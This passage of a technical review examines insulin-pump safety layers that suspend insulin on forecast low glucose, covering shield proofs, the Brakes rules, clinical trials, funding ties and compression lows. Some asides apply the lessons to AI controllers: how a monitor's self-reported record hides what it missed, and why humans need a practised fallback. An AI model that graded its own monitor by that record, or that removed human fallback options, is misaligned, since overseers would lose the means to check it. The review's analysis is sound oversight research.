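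A surplus bolus should be stopped before delivery, because once 3 units are in the body and no food is coming, the pump can no longer prevent low glucose. A shield of the kind that Alshiekh and colleagues describe would block the bolus for that reason. But a fully cautious shield would also have to allow for the user skipping any meal, and it would then refuse nearly every meal bolus. A usable shield has to assume that people will eat what they say they will, so its guarantee is only as reliable as that assumption.

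### What a safety margin can prove

A forecast with a margin supports a narrow proof. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) gives the proof for a danger line of 70 mg/dL, and also tests a forecast-based shield on learned dosing controllers in a simulator. Let e be the margin and let a be a small probability.

We assume that, for any action, the forecast stays at most e above true glucose throughout the forecast period with probability at least 1 − a.

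Rule: permit an action only if its forecast stays at or above 70 + e for the whole period.

Result: after a permitted action, true glucose stays at or above 70 for the whole period, with probability at least 1 − a.

The proof takes four steps:

1. The rule permitted the action, so the forecast is at least 70 + e at every moment.
2. With probability at least 1 − a, true glucose is never more than e below the forecast.
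3. Whenever that is so, true glucose is at least (70 + e) − e = 70 at every moment.
4. The result therefore holds with probability at least 1 − a.

Kwon and colleagues set their limit at 80 mg/dL, which makes e equal to 10. Basal-IQ uses the same limit for its forecast. If, in every situation, at most 5% of its forecasts were more than 10 mg/dL too high, a decision to keep delivering insulin would have at least a 95% chance of being safe for the next half hour.

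The result depends only on forecasts that are too high. Forecasts that are too low cause false suspensions, which the theorem does not account for, so a pump that always forecast zero glucose would satisfy it and never deliver insulin.

The probability applies to a single decision, and a pump makes many. A day contains 48 half-hour periods, so if a is 5%, the theorem still allows an average of 2.4 periods with a low per day. To reduce that to about one every 20 days, a would have to be about 0.1%.

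A designer can also underestimate a by measuring it over all forecasts, including those for actions the rule blocks. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 forecasts are too high by more than e, so the designer estimates a at 5%. If the rule blocks 500 of the 1,000 actions and the forecasts for those were accurate, then all 50 errors are among the 500 permitted actions, and the true risk is up to 10%. Kwon and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the forecast is reliable for every action, but this is much harder to establish than reliability on average. Training could make the problem worse if it pushed a learned controller towards actions whose forecasts were too high.

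### What breaks the guarantee

The most serious gap is harm that comes after the forecast period. In the example with three surplus units, every decision to keep the pump running passes the test because glucose stays above 70 for the next half hour. The theorem holds throughout, yet the person still has a serious low. This can happen because the theorem covers only the actions that the rule permits and doesn't guarantee that a safe action is left once the rule refuses one. The recoverability condition is meant to provide that guarantee.

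A longer forecast would cover more of that harm, but because it also magnifies sensor noise, the designer would need a larger e.

Even a small sensor error can exceed the margin. The theorem compares the forecast with true glucose, so e has to cover sensor error as well as forecast error. If the newest reading is 8 mg/dL too high, a straight-line forecast like Basal-IQ's comes out 20 mg/dL higher, which is twice the margin.

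Exercise is dangerous because it can lower glucose faster than the recent trend suggests, and its effect can last well after the activity ends. Kushner and colleagues note that no available sensor can accurately predict meals or exercise, so the user has to announce them. An unannounced meal is less dangerous for a rule that can only stop insulin, because the meal makes the forecast more likely to be too low, but it is a bigger problem for a controller that also doses. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals or acute stress may invalidate their shield's forecasts.

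According to Vettoretti and Facchinetti, Stenerson and colleagues added a motion sensor to the Stanford algorithm in 2014 so that it stopped insulin during physical activity if glucose was below 180 mg/dL and falling. In simulation, the motion sensor improved protection against lows caused by exercise, while a heart-rate monitor added little. The rule could stop the pump regardless of the glucose forecast, which let it act earlier but made it less precise.

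### Brakes and power brakes

A different response is to reduce insulin gradually as the risk increases. From 2010, Boris Kovatchev's group at the University of Virginia developed two such rules, called Brakes and Power Brakes. Both multiply the planned basal rate by

φ = 1 / (1 + Γ × R)

where R is a risk score that increases as glucose gets lower, and Γ sets how strongly the rule reacts for a particular patient.

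Brakes averages the CGM readings from the last 15 minutes and acts when that average is below 120 mg/dL and falling. Power Brakes uses a Kalman filter to forecast glucose 15 minutes ahead from the CGM readings and the pump's record of delivered insulin. Each rule restores the full basal rate once its glucose estimate starts to rise.

The researchers compared Brakes and Power Brakes on virtual patients. When they set the basal rate too high, 59% of patients had a low without either rule, 26% with Brakes and 7% with Power Brakes. They then gave the patients a meal bolus but no meal. Brakes shortened the resulting lows but prevented none of them, while Power Brakes prevented 32 out of 90.

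These results fit the arithmetic well. Excess basal insulin builds up slowly enough for reducing delivery to work. After a missed meal, the rule has to act before glucose falls much, and only Power Brakes had the insulin record needed to do this. Even so, it failed in nearly two-thirds of cases. Adding advice to eat 15 grams of carbohydrate whenever the forecast dropped below 80 eliminated almost all of the lows. Carbohydrate raises glucose directly, which the pump cannot do, but this works only if the person is awake and follows the advice.

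The group later tested a version of Power Brakes that used the previous 30 days of CGM data to adjust its forecast to the time of day, and started reducing insulin at either 120 or 140 mg/dL depending on the person's history. The improvement in simulation was modest, and hardly justifies giving up a fixed limit, which is one of the features that make PLGS easy to check.

### A safety layer between the controller and the pump

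The safety supervision module from Patek's group is a variant of Power Brakes. In *Modular Closed-Loop Control of Diabetes* (2012), Patek and coauthors combine it with a layer that connects the software to the devices and a range correction module that keeps glucose steady. Engineers can replace one layer without rebuilding the others.

Because the module corrects for insulin on board, it is closer to a recoverability test than anything in Basal-IQ. But it reduces insulin only when the CGM reading is below 112.5 mg/dL and falling. In the example with three surplus units, glucose reaches that level about 67 minutes after the bolus, only three minutes before Basal-IQ would stop insulin. The correction therefore makes the reduction larger but barely earlier.

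The delay probably has a good reason. After an ordinary meal bolus, a person has a lot of insulin on board, mostly to cover food that has not yet raised the CGM reading. A rule that subtracted all that insulin immediately would cut the basal rate after every meal.

Patek's group tested the module over one simulated day in which the virtual patients had altered insulin sensitivity and badly set basal rates. With the module running, the patients spent no time in hypoglycemia, but their glucose was higher overall. Switching on the range correction module brought it back down. The test used the first release of the simulator, and Vettoretti and Facchinetti point out that nobody had repeated such tests over longer periods in the more realistic simulators that came later.

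### Is a gradual reduction better than a full stop?

Gradual reduction cuts most of the planned insulin by the time the forecast reaches Basal-IQ's limit. Kwon and colleagues give a standard version of Kovatchev's risk score, which is zero at about 112.5 mg/dL. With that score and Γ set to 1, as in the supervision module, the pump would deliver about 68% of the planned rate at a glucose of 100 mg/dL, 37% at 90, 20% at 80 and 11% at 70. For the person in the worked example, delivering 20% instead of nothing for half an hour adds 0.08 units of insulin, which lowers glucose by 4 mg/dL. Vettoretti and Facchinetti also expect gradual reduction and full suspension to have very similar effects, because the curve is so steep.

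The gradual rule starts earlier than Basal-IQ, by about 25 minutes in the example with three surplus units if both use the same half-hour forecast. But its early reductions are small. Together they would withhold only about 0.13 extra units of insulin, which would offset 7 mg/dL of the 150 mg/dL fall.

In many machines, a smooth override also avoids abrupt switching between two controllers, which Hobbs and colleagues warn can wear out parts and make passengers uncomfortable. In a pump, slow insulin absorption smooths out most of the effect of switching. Each dose acts over several hours, so five minutes on followed by five minutes off has almost the same effect as running steadily at half the rate. A full stop that the pump rechecks every five minutes can therefore act much like a gradual reduction, with only two possible outputs to verify. A car or an aircraft responds to each command within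 seconds, so an on–off rule there would lose this smoothing.

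## Clinical trials of automatic suspension

If the arithmetic is right, suspending insulin should work well against a slow fall in glucose and badly against a sudden one. Researchers have tested this in clinics by deliberately causing lows, with staff standing by to treat them. Home trials measure how many lows people still have after weeks or months with automatic suspension, and how much extra high glucose they have as a result.

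### Lows caused on purpose

*Performance of a predictive algorithm in sensor-augmented pump therapy* (Abraham, de Bock and colleagues, 2015) describes an Australian trial that caused lows in three ways. Some participants exercised at moderate intensity for 30 to 60 minutes, others received an insulin bolus, and others had their basal rate raised overnight. Each participant did this on two separate days, one with PLGS on and one with it off, in random order. PLGS stopped basal insulin when it forecast that glucose would reach about 80 mg/dL in 30 minutes. The researchers monitored each person until plasma glucose fell to 50 mg/dL or symptoms appeared.

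| Cause of the low | People whose pump stopped | Average lowest glucose, PLGS off (mg/dL) | Average lowest glucose, PLGS on (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 9 of 13 | 61 | 63 |
| Insulin bolus | 27 | 60 | 67 |
| Raised overnight basal rate | 6 of 6 | 49 | 70 |

PLGS helped most when the basal rate was raised, as expected from the arithmetic, although this result came from six people and was only borderline significant. During exercise the gain was 2 mg/dL, which could easily be due to chance. In four of the 13 people who exercised, the pump never suspended insulin.

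In the bolus experiment, 24 of 28 people needed treatment without PLGS, meaning that they had symptoms or their glucose fell below 50 mg/dL, but only five did with it. This can still fit the claim that a suspension can't undo a bolus, because PLGS raised the average lowest glucose, which stayed below 70, by only 7 mg/dL. A rise that small can spare many people treatment if most of them would otherwise have ended up just past the cut-off. The boluses probably had about as much effect as the one surplus unit in the worked example, where glucose bottomed out at 60 mg/dL without a suspension and 73 with one, and much less than the three surplus units that no suspension could offset.

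Medtronic's MiniMed 640G had a lower success rate in a study at eight clinics, even though the researchers also tried to cause lows by raising the basal rate, which is the cause the pump should handle best. They set the pump's limit at 65 mg/dL, so it stopped insulin when the forecast was 85 or lower. Of the 69 people who completed the test, 27 still had a low, defined as at least two consecutive plasma readings of 65 or less. The researchers reported a prevention rate of 60%, but this assumes that all 69 would have gone low without the suspension.

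### Stopping insulin for no reason

Most PLGS trials provide little evidence about the harm of a false suspension, because the pumps stop mainly for people whose glucose is falling. Many of these people have more insulin on board than they need, so they are the least likely to be hurt by a stop. Someone whose pump stops because of a bad sensor reading may have no surplus insulin.

*Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, an early review, describes concerns that threshold suspend would cause high glucose, especially after a false alarm. The studies available then had found only mild rebounds in glucose and very little ketone production.

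*Safety of nighttime 2-hour suspension of Basal insulin* (Sherr, Palau Collazo and colleagues, 2013) tested whether it is safe to suspend basal insulin at night. The 17 participants, who had type 1 diabetes and an average age of 24, measured their glucose and ketones at 9 p.m. and then fasted until morning. On some nights the pump ran as usual, and on others it delivered no basal insulin for two hours, starting at a random time after 11:30 p.m., whatever the person's glucose was.

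After nights with a stop, morning glucose averaged 191 mg/dL, compared with 141 mg/dL after ordinary nights. Ketones averaged 0.13 mmol/L, compared with 0.09, and Sherr and colleagues considered this difference too small to matter clinically. Both ketone averages are far below 1.6 mmol/L, the level that counts as moderately high. Participants also woke with low glucose less often after a stop.

The stops were timed at random, regardless of whether the person needed one, so the experiment is the best available measure of the harm from one false suspension. The rise of 50 mg/dL was somewhat less than the 70 or so that the clinicians' rule of thumb gives for a two-hour stop, but it still pushed the average morning reading above the target range. There was almost no movement towards ketoacidosis.

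But the experiment covers only favorable conditions. It had just 17 participants, who were fairly young and had well-controlled diabetes. Their pumps stopped once a night, whereas Basal-IQ's cap allows another two-hour stop after insulin has resumed for 30 minutes. The researchers measured ketones only in the morning, so they could have missed a peak a few hours earlier. The results also don't show what would happen to someone who was ill, or whose infusion set was already failing when the pump stopped.

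Engineers could test override layers on other machines the same way, by triggering the backup action at random when nothing is wrong and measuring the damage. For many machines, they would have to do this in simulation or on a test track. They could justify using a forecast as crude as an insulin pump's only if the damage was small.

### Threshold suspend at home

*Insulin pump therapy with automated insulin suspension in response to hypoglycemia* was an early home study of Medtronic's Paradigm Veo in which 31 adults used threshold suspend for three weeks. The pumps stopped insulin 166 times. Two-thirds of the daytime stops ended within ten minutes, presumably because the user was awake and dealt with the alarm. Of the 166 stops, 20 lasted the full two hours. Night-time lows decreased among the people at greatest risk of them.

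Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013) reported the larger trial, ASPIRE In-Home, in *Threshold-based insulin-pump interruption for reduction of hypoglycemia*. They randomly assigned 247 people with a record of night-time lows to use an insulin pump and a CGM for three months, either with or without threshold suspend. According to a summary from the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2013), the suspend limit started at 70 mg/dL and could later go as high as 90 mg/dL.

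People with threshold suspend had 1.5 night-time lows a week, 32% fewer than the 2.2 in the control group. A measure that combines how far glucose falls with how long it stays down was 37.5% lower in the threshold suspend group. The two groups had similar changes in HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. So the suspensions did not noticeably raise average glucose, but they also did not prevent all night-time lows.

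The pumps stopped insulin for the full two hours on 1,438 occasions at night. Sensor glucose varied widely afterwards, though the average of 93 mg/dL seems a good level at which to restart insulin. According to a later critique, also from ACP (2013), glucose was still low after two hours in 33% of suspensions. On the Paradigm Veo's cycle, a person whose glucose was still low would then receive basal insulin for four hours without any further automatic stop.

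The critique also objects that the researchers excluded people with a history of severe hypoglycemia, who had the most to gain, and relied on a technically trained care team. It recommends finding the cause of the lows, such as a basal rate that is too high. That advice applies to any override layer, since frequent interventions may mean that the controller underneath needs fixing.

### The same person, with and without PLGS

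The clearest evidence for predictive suspension at home comes from a trial of the Stanford algorithm with the Kalman filter. In *A Randomized Trial of a Home System to Reduce Nocturnal Hypoglycemia*, Maahs, Calhoun and colleagues (2014) studied 45 people aged 15 to 45 for 42 nights each. A random schedule on the bedside laptop switched the algorithm on for about half of the nights. Participants did not know which nights, so expecting protection could not lead them to eat differently or take less insulin. Each person also served as their own control, which removed most of the effect of differences between people.

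An alarm sounded at 60 mg/dL on every night, with or without the algorithm. The comparison therefore measures what suspension adds to an alarm.

| Outcome | Algorithm off | Algorithm on |
|---|---|---|
| Nights with a sensor reading of 60 mg/dL or less | 33% | 21% |
| Nights with more than two hours at 60 mg/dL or less | 11% | 3% |
| Median time below 60 mg/dL per eight hours | 23 minutes | 7 minutes |
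| Nights on which the person ate carbohydrate | 15% | 8% |
| Mornings with blood glucose of 70 mg/dL or less | 9% | 2% |
| Mornings with blood glucose above 180 mg/dL | 21% | 27% |
| Mornings with blood glucose above 250 mg/dL | 6% | 6% |

The algorithm was better at shortening lows than at preventing them. The share of nights with any low fell by about a third, while the share with a low of more than two hours fell by about three-quarters. The reduction in long lows probably matters more for safety, because the four night-time seizures that Buckingham's group had documented all followed lows of more than two hours.

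The algorithm reduced lows much more after the first three hours of the night. During those three hours, the chance of a low was 14% with the algorithm and 18% without it. For people who had no low in that time, the chance of one later in the night was 8% with the algorithm and 18% without it. Maahs and colleagues attribute the smaller early effect to insulin that people had taken before they switched the system on, and they expect the same limitation in any artificial pancreas that people use for only part of the day.

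The trial also gives a rough idea of how often the pump stopped unnecessarily. It suspended insulin on 76% of nights when the algorithm was on, but glucose reached 70 mg/dL or less on only 45% of nights when it was off. Random assignment should have made the two sets of nights alike, so on at least 31 of every 100 nights the pump stopped although glucose would have stayed above 70 anyway. These false suspensions were frequent but mostly did little harm. On a typical night with a suspension, insulin was off for a total of 71 minutes, and median morning glucose was 144 mg/dL across all nights with the algorithm, compared with 129 without it.

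The trial counted lows with the same sensor that triggered the suspensions, which Maahs and colleagues acknowledge could slightly exaggerate the benefit. They asked four clinicians, who did not know whether the algorithm had been on, to look for drops in glucose that seemed physically implausible. Leaving out those nights changed the result very little, with lows on 18% of nights with the algorithm and 30% without. The morning finger-prick tests are stronger evidence because they used a separate meter, and they also showed far fewer lows with the algorithm.

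Judging an AI controller's monitor by the monitor's own record of the dangers it prevented would have an equivalent weakness, because the record would omit every danger the monitor missed. An independent measurement, even an occasional one, would be more convincing.

### Ketones after a night of suspensions

A separate analysis of the same trial covered ketone tests from 1,954 mornings. The pump suspended insulin at least once on 744 of the 977 nights with the algorithm on, again 76%. Blood ketones were 0.6 mmol/L or more after 11 of those 744 nights (1.5%). Maahs and colleagues also used a higher cut-off of 1.0 mmol/L and found raised ketones on 0.1% of mornings after nights with the algorithm and 0.3% after nights without it.

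These results agree with the random-stop experiment and cover many more nights, but the conditions were again favorable. Participants could start the system only if their blood glucose was between 90 and 270 mg/dL at bedtime, and the researchers told them to avoid using it when they were ill. These sensible precautions also excluded many of the nights on which a suspension would be most likely to contribute to ketoacidosis.

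### Children had fewer lows and higher mornings

Buckingham, Raghinaru and colleagues repeated their 42-night design with 45 children aged 11 to 14 and 36 aged 4 to 10 (*Predictive Low-Glucose Insulin Suspension Reduces Duration of Nocturnal Hypoglycemia in Children*, 2015). In the older group, median time below 70 mg/dL fell from 10.1% of the night to 4.6%, or from about 48 minutes to 22 over an eight-hour night. In the younger group, it fell from 6.2% to 3.1%, or from about 30 minutes to 15.

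High glucose increased more in the older children. Their average morning reading rose from 159 to 176 mg/dL, and Vettoretti and Facchinetti report that the share of mornings above 180 rose from 32% to 42%. The younger group's average rose only from 154 to 158, which could be chance. Buckingham and colleagues found no difference in morning ketones in either age group. *Ketone production in children with type 1 diabetes* (2017) reports that the ketone data from children aged 4 to 14 came from 3,500 nights.

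A family may reasonably accept high glucose on one more morning in every ten in exchange for halving the time a sleeping child spends with low glucose. But the extra high glucose recurs regularly, and a 42-night trial is far too short to measure its long-term damage.

### Day and night, for weeks or months

Meals, exercise and boluses make daytime forecasts less reliable, so the benefit of suspension over a full 24 hours can differ considerably from its benefit at night.

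In PROLOG, the trial that Tandem submitted for the approval of Basal-IQ, children, adolescents and adults used the pump at home both with and without the suspension rule. Median time below 70 mg/dL was about a fifth lower with the rule, at 2.6% (about 37 minutes a day) compared with 3.2% (about 46 minutes) without it. The rule stopped insulin delivery about five times a day, mostly for short periods.

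The longest of these home trials found a larger reduction in hypoglycemia. *Reduction in hypoglycemia with the predictive low-Glucose management system* (Abraham, Nicholas and colleagues, 2018) reports a six-month trial of 154 children and adolescents. All of them used a pump and a CGM, and 80 also had the predictive suspend function on the MiniMed 640G. Those 80 spent 1.5% of their time below 63 mg/dL, compared with 2.6% in the other group, and the benefit appeared both by day and by night. Participants without the function averaged 227 lows of more than 20 minutes a year, and those with it still averaged 139, or between two and three a week.

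The two trials used different sensors, participants of different ages, and different durations and definitions of a low, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the 640G's longer stops explain its better result, or which rule is better.

Average HbA1c at six months was 7.8% with the suspend function and 7.6% without it. Abraham and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, but this does not rule out a modest increase with the suspend function. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads without adjusting for baseline differences between the groups, runs from about 0.1 percentage points lower with the suspend function to about 0.5 higher, an increase that would matter to a clinician.

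Participants reported no change in quality of life, which is mildly disappointing for a function meant to relieve families of worry, though the suspensions evidently didn't make life worse. In a later analysis, *Characteristics of Automated Insulin Suspension and Glucose Responses*, Abraham, Smith and colleagues (2019) found that suspensions lasted longer at night than during the day and were followed by fewer swings in glucose.

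Another trial of the 640G, led by Tadej Battelino in Ljubljana, compared the pump with and without prediction in 100 children and adolescents. HealthDay (2017) reported significantly fewer lows in the group with prediction. *Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC Versus PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Beck and Raghinaru, 2020) cites PROLOG and the six-month trial among the majority that found PLGS does not substantially increase high glucose, and cites Battelino's trial as an exception.

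The randomized SMILE trial enrolled adults at high risk of severe hypoglycemia. *Predicting Factors Associated with Hypoglycemia Reduction with Automated Predictive Insulin Suspension* analyzes the participants who used the 640G's suspend function. Those who started with the most readings below 54 mg/dL had the largest reductions in hypoglycemia, which makes sense because someone who rarely goes low has little to gain. But the analysis left out the control group. People who have just had an unusually bad period tend to improve whatever treatment they get, so some of the apparent benefit for the worst affected may have nothing to do with the pump.

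### What people lost when they gave up a closed loop

Brown and colleagues compared PLGS with a closed-loop system on the same pump and sensor. Their 109 participants, aged 14 to 72, had just used Tandem's closed-loop system, Control-IQ, for six months in an earlier trial. The researchers randomly assigned 54 of them to stay on it for another 13 weeks and 55 to switch to Basal-IQ, the PLGS system. Since the hardware was identical, any difference should come from how the software controlled insulin.

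| Outcome (average) | Stayed on closed loop | Moved to PLGS |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range before the earlier trial | 59.1% | 61.8% |
| Time in range in the last 13 weeks of the earlier trial | 71.1% | 70.0% |
| Time in range after assignment | 67.6% | 60.4% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL after assignment | 1.75% | 1.84% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL after assignment | 0.29% | 0.31% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL after assignment | 31% | 38% |
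| HbA1c after assignment | 7.18% | 7.53% |

PLGS protected against lows nearly as well as the closed loop. After adjustment for baseline differences, the 95% interval for the difference in time below 70 extended no more than about six minutes a day in either direction. But those who switched to PLGS lost all the time in range they had gained from the closed loop. The adjusted difference in time in range between the groups was 5.9 percentage points, or about 1.4 hours a day. Nearly all of it was due to high glucose, which PLGS cannot correct because it can only withhold insulin.

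Two features of the trial could have affected the size of that gap. The researchers telephoned the PLGS group after one and two weeks to review their data and adjust their treatment, but did not call the closed-loop group. The calls probably helped the PLGS group, if they had any effect. But people who had let an algorithm handle their high glucose for six months may have been out of practice at doing it themselves. If so, part of the loss might have faded with time.

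Brown and colleagues tested PLGS over a preset program as a replacement for a closed-loop controller. They did not measure what PLGS added on top of a closed loop, which is an important gap for evaluating an override layer. The other home trials here also tested suspension over a preset program, so they are only indirect evidence about a rule that interrupts a controller able to respond.

### Why the researchers paused the closed loop

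For about four weeks of the comparison, 50 of the 54 people in the closed-loop group had no closed-loop control. Brown and colleagues kept those weeks in their main analysis, which compares people by the group they joined, regardless of what happened afterwards. When they left the weeks out, time in range in the closed-loop group rose to 69.1%, and its adjusted advantage over PLGS grew from 5.9 to 7.5 percentage points. The main result therefore understates the benefit of a working closed loop.

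A software error in Control-IQ led to the pause. In a March 6 statement, Tandem Diabetes Care (2019) said that under specific conditions the pump mishandled CGM data, which could affect both its glucose forecasts and its automatic dosing. The company attributed the pause to an increased risk of hypoglycemia.

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) write in their report on the earlier trial, *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, that the error wrongly stopped insulin for up to several hours in some cases. In others, the pump gave an erroneous bolus when delivery restarted. Nobody had a serious adverse event. Participants went back to using their pumps without automatic control until Tandem sent out a software update, which they installed at home.

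One of these failures was an unwanted suspension of insulin, the action PLGS relies on for safety, and the other was the kind of sudden dose that a suspension can't undo. Control-IQ also includes what Brown and colleagues call a "dedicated hypoglycemia safety module". Neither account describes what the module did during the error. If it received the same mishandled data as the rest of the software, it probably would not have detected the problem.

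The researchers avoided that problem by removing automatic control. Participants could go back to a preset program and their own decisions because they already knew how to manage a pump that way. A system run by an AI controller would need an equally familiar way to operate without it, and the people in charge would have to stay in practice.

Tandem's chief executive presented the discovery as a benefit of large trials, which can reveal rare faults that smaller ones miss. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, cautioned that if a supposedly infrequent fault turned up among 168 people, rarer ones might appear once many more people used the system.

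### Who paid for the evidence

Manufacturers have supported much of this research. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, covers 11 studies of threshold and predictive suspension with 1,130 participants. Manufacturers funded five of the studies and provided in-kind support for three more. Industry funded ASPIRE In-Home, and one researcher on the Australian clinic experiments worked for Medtronic.

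Even publicly funded trials had commercial connections. The US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases paid for the comparison of closed loop and PLGS, and Tandem supplied the closed-loop systems and technical help. The company saw the manuscript before publication but took no part in analyzing the data. In this small field, the people who design the rules often test them too. Among the researchers, Kovatchev received royalties from patents on reducing insulin smoothly to prevent lows, and Buckingham held a patent on an algorithm for predicting hypoglycemia.

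Sponsorship probably doesn't explain the main finding. The night-by-night trial had public funding, its participants didn't know when the algorithm was on, and its reduction in lows was at least as large as ASPIRE's. Sponsorship more likely influenced who took part and what the researchers compared. A manufacturer has an obvious reason to test a new function against a pump without it, but much less reason to fund a search for rare harm.

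### Severe events are too rare to count

Automatic suspension most needs to prevent severe hypoglycemia, in which a person needs help from somebody else. In ASPIRE, four people had a severe event, all in the control group. Even if suspension had made no difference, there was about a one in 15 chance that all four would be in that group. In the comparison of closed loop and PLGS, nobody had a severe event.

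There is some evidence that automatic suspension helps people at higher risk. *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review covering children and adolescents, concludes that threshold suspend reduces moderate to severe events, particularly in people who have trouble sensing their own lows. But most trials enroll people who seldom have such events. In the earlier closed-loop trial, seven of the 168 participants (about 4%) had experienced severe hypoglycemia in the previous year. Researchers would need roughly 1,200 people in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting a halving of that rate. The 11 studies in the systematic review had fewer participants than that in total.

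Harm from the suspensions themselves is just as hard to measure. No one developed ketoacidosis in the ASPIRE suspend group or in the group that moved from a closed loop to PLGS. Three people in the PLGS group had high glucose with raised ketones, two because an infusion set failed and one during an illness with a kidney stone. With no cases of ketoacidosis in the two groups' combined 44 or so person-years of observation, a common rule of thumb (three divided by the time observed) puts the highest plausible rate at about 7 cases per 100 person-years.

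Five of the 168 people in the closed-loop trial, or about 3%, had had ketoacidosis in the year before they joined. A suspend rule could therefore have doubled the risk of ketoacidosis without any cases occurring in either group.

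## Records of ordinary use: false lows, rebounds and user behavior

Records from ordinary use cover far more people than any trial of automatic suspension. They include people who sleep on their sensors, eat after the pump has stopped insulin, or change their doses without telling a researcher. But nobody randomly assigned these people to a treatment, so it is much harder to tell what caused a change in their glucose.

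### What Basal-IQ users uploaded

In *Early Real-World Hypoglycemia Outcomes with Use of the Tandem Basal-IQ Technology System*, Pinsker, Castorino and colleagues analyzed data that people voluntarily uploaded during the first months after Basal-IQ's approval. After three weeks, users spent a median of 1.0% of their time below 70 mg/dL, or about 14 minutes a day. The figure was 1.1% after nine weeks, compared with 2.6% in PROLOG, Tandem's approval trial.

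People using Basal-IQ outside the trial appear to have had fewer lows than those using it in the trial, most likely because the people who uploaded their data were less prone to lows in the first place. The number and length of suspensions were similar in both groups, and the pumps suspended insulin at the same average glucose, 104 mg/dL.

Comparing the same people before and after they start using PLGS removes that problem. medwireNews' *Predictive low-glucose insulin suspend system cuts hypoglycemia in real world* (2019) describes a study of more than 8,000 Basal-IQ users, who kept the function on 98% of the time. It reports a significant reduction in lows, but only 1,371 of the users, about one in six, had at least 21 days of CGM data from before they started using it. *Improvement in Hypoglycemia Outcomes in a Pediatric Population Using Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend* includes before-and-after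 data for 491 of 2,696 children.

The people in these smaller groups already had a CGM and chose to adopt Basal-IQ soon after its release. Anyone who disliked it and went back to an older pump would be missing from the data. Some users may also have changed their insulin settings when they started Basal-IQ.

Tandem runs the application that collects the uploads, hosts two of these analyses on its website, and worked with a university group on the 8,000-user study, according to UC San Diego's *Basal-IQ*. Because Tandem holds the records, it can choose which comparisons to publish, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

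The large study averaged 65 days of data per user, about 1,400 person-years in total. That would be enough to detect some of the rare harms that trials miss, if the uploads recorded them. But a glucose trace does not include a diagnosis, and a hospital stay for ketoacidosis might appear only as a gap in the data.

### Forty users in South Korea

*Effectiveness of Predicted Low-Glucose Suspend Pump Technology in the Prevention of Hypoglycemia*, by Yoo, Kim and Kim, compares 14 days of data before PLGS was switched on with 14 days after, for 40 people at 14 clinics. The participants used the DIA:CONN G8, a Korean pump controlled through a smartphone app. Unlike Basal-IQ, its version of PLGS has no maximum suspension time. Yoo, Kim and Kim report no outside funding or conflicts of interest.

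| Average | Before PLGS | With PLGS |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight time below 70 mg/dL | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL, day and night | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL, day and night | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 31.3% | 31.2% |
| Basal insulin per day | 16.8 units | 17.1 units |
| Bolus insulin per day | 33.1 units | 37.0 units |

Of these changes, only the overnight reduction was statistically significant, and only barely (p = 0.045). Yoo and colleagues put it at five minutes a night, although 0.3% of an eight-hour night is about a minute and a half. The participants already had few lows, so they had little to gain. Yoo and colleagues also cite a study of the MiniMed 640G and Basal-IQ in ordinary use, which found larger reductions, of 2.5 and 3.0 percentage points.

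They put more weight on a combined risk score for high and low glucose, which improved from 38.8 to 34.6. The score is a weighted sum of times in different glucose ranges, so applying its formula to the published averages should give about the same improvement, but it gives only about one point. Until somebody explains the difference, the score adds little to the case for PLGS.

The increase in bolus insulin may matter more. The pumps suspended basal insulin for an average of 112 minutes a day, which would withhold about 1.3 units at the average basal rate, while users took 3.9 more units a day in boluses. This increase could be due to chance (p = 0.058), but Yoo and colleagues suggest that users may have feared lows less and treated high glucose more aggressively, or may have mistaken the rise after a suspension for a sign that they needed more insulin. If they made that mistake, PLGS would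 be prompting some of the doses that it later had to counteract.

### Lying on the sensor

A compression low usually happens when someone sleeps on their CGM. Idi, Manzoni and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unsupervised Retrospective Detection of Pressure Induced Failures in Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* that the pressure interferes with the movement of glucose and oxygen to the sensor. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* also cites reduced blood flow under the sensor. The reading drops steeply and climbs back when the person rolls over. An episode lasts about 45 minutes on average.

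Suppose a sleeping person's glucose is steady at 120 mg/dL, but pressure on the sensor produces three successive readings of 120, 110 and 100. A straight line through them reaches 40 half an hour later, so Basal-IQ stops insulin. If the pump stays off for 45 minutes, it withholds about 0.7 units at the average basal rate in PROLOG. By the clinicians' rule of thumb, this eventually leaves glucose about 26 mg/dL higher, at around 146, still within the target range.

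One compression low should therefore do little harm to someone who starts near the middle of the range. But several in one night would add up, and someone who starts at 170 mg/dL would end up too high. In the experiment with random two-hour suspensions, the average rise was larger, at 50 mg/dL.

A closed-loop system faces a second danger when the pressure on the sensor ends. Bequette, Cameron and colleagues (2016) warn in *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* that the controller could treat the steep recovery in its readings as a meal and deliver too much insulin, causing a real low. PLGS can't respond this way because it never delivers more insulin than programmed.

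*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) tested, in simulation, an approach close to training a controller to ignore sudden drops. It rewarded a learned controller for giving more insulin when glucose changed by more than 15 mg/dL between readings. The controller's dose after a compression low rose from 0.024 to 0.032 units a minute, but the overall benefit was minimal, possibly because the controller was already compensating for these events. The approach also seems risky, since extra insulin during a real fall would make the fall worse.

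### Can software recognize a false low?

Good figures on how often compression lows occur are hard to find. *Susceptibility of interstitial continuous glucose monitor performance to sleeping position* (2013) describes the earlier evidence as anecdotal. Idi and colleagues simulated between one and ten episodes per virtual patient over ten days, using a distribution centered on three. They based this distribution on earlier work by Baysal and colleagues, but it is an assumption rather than a measured rate for the whole population.

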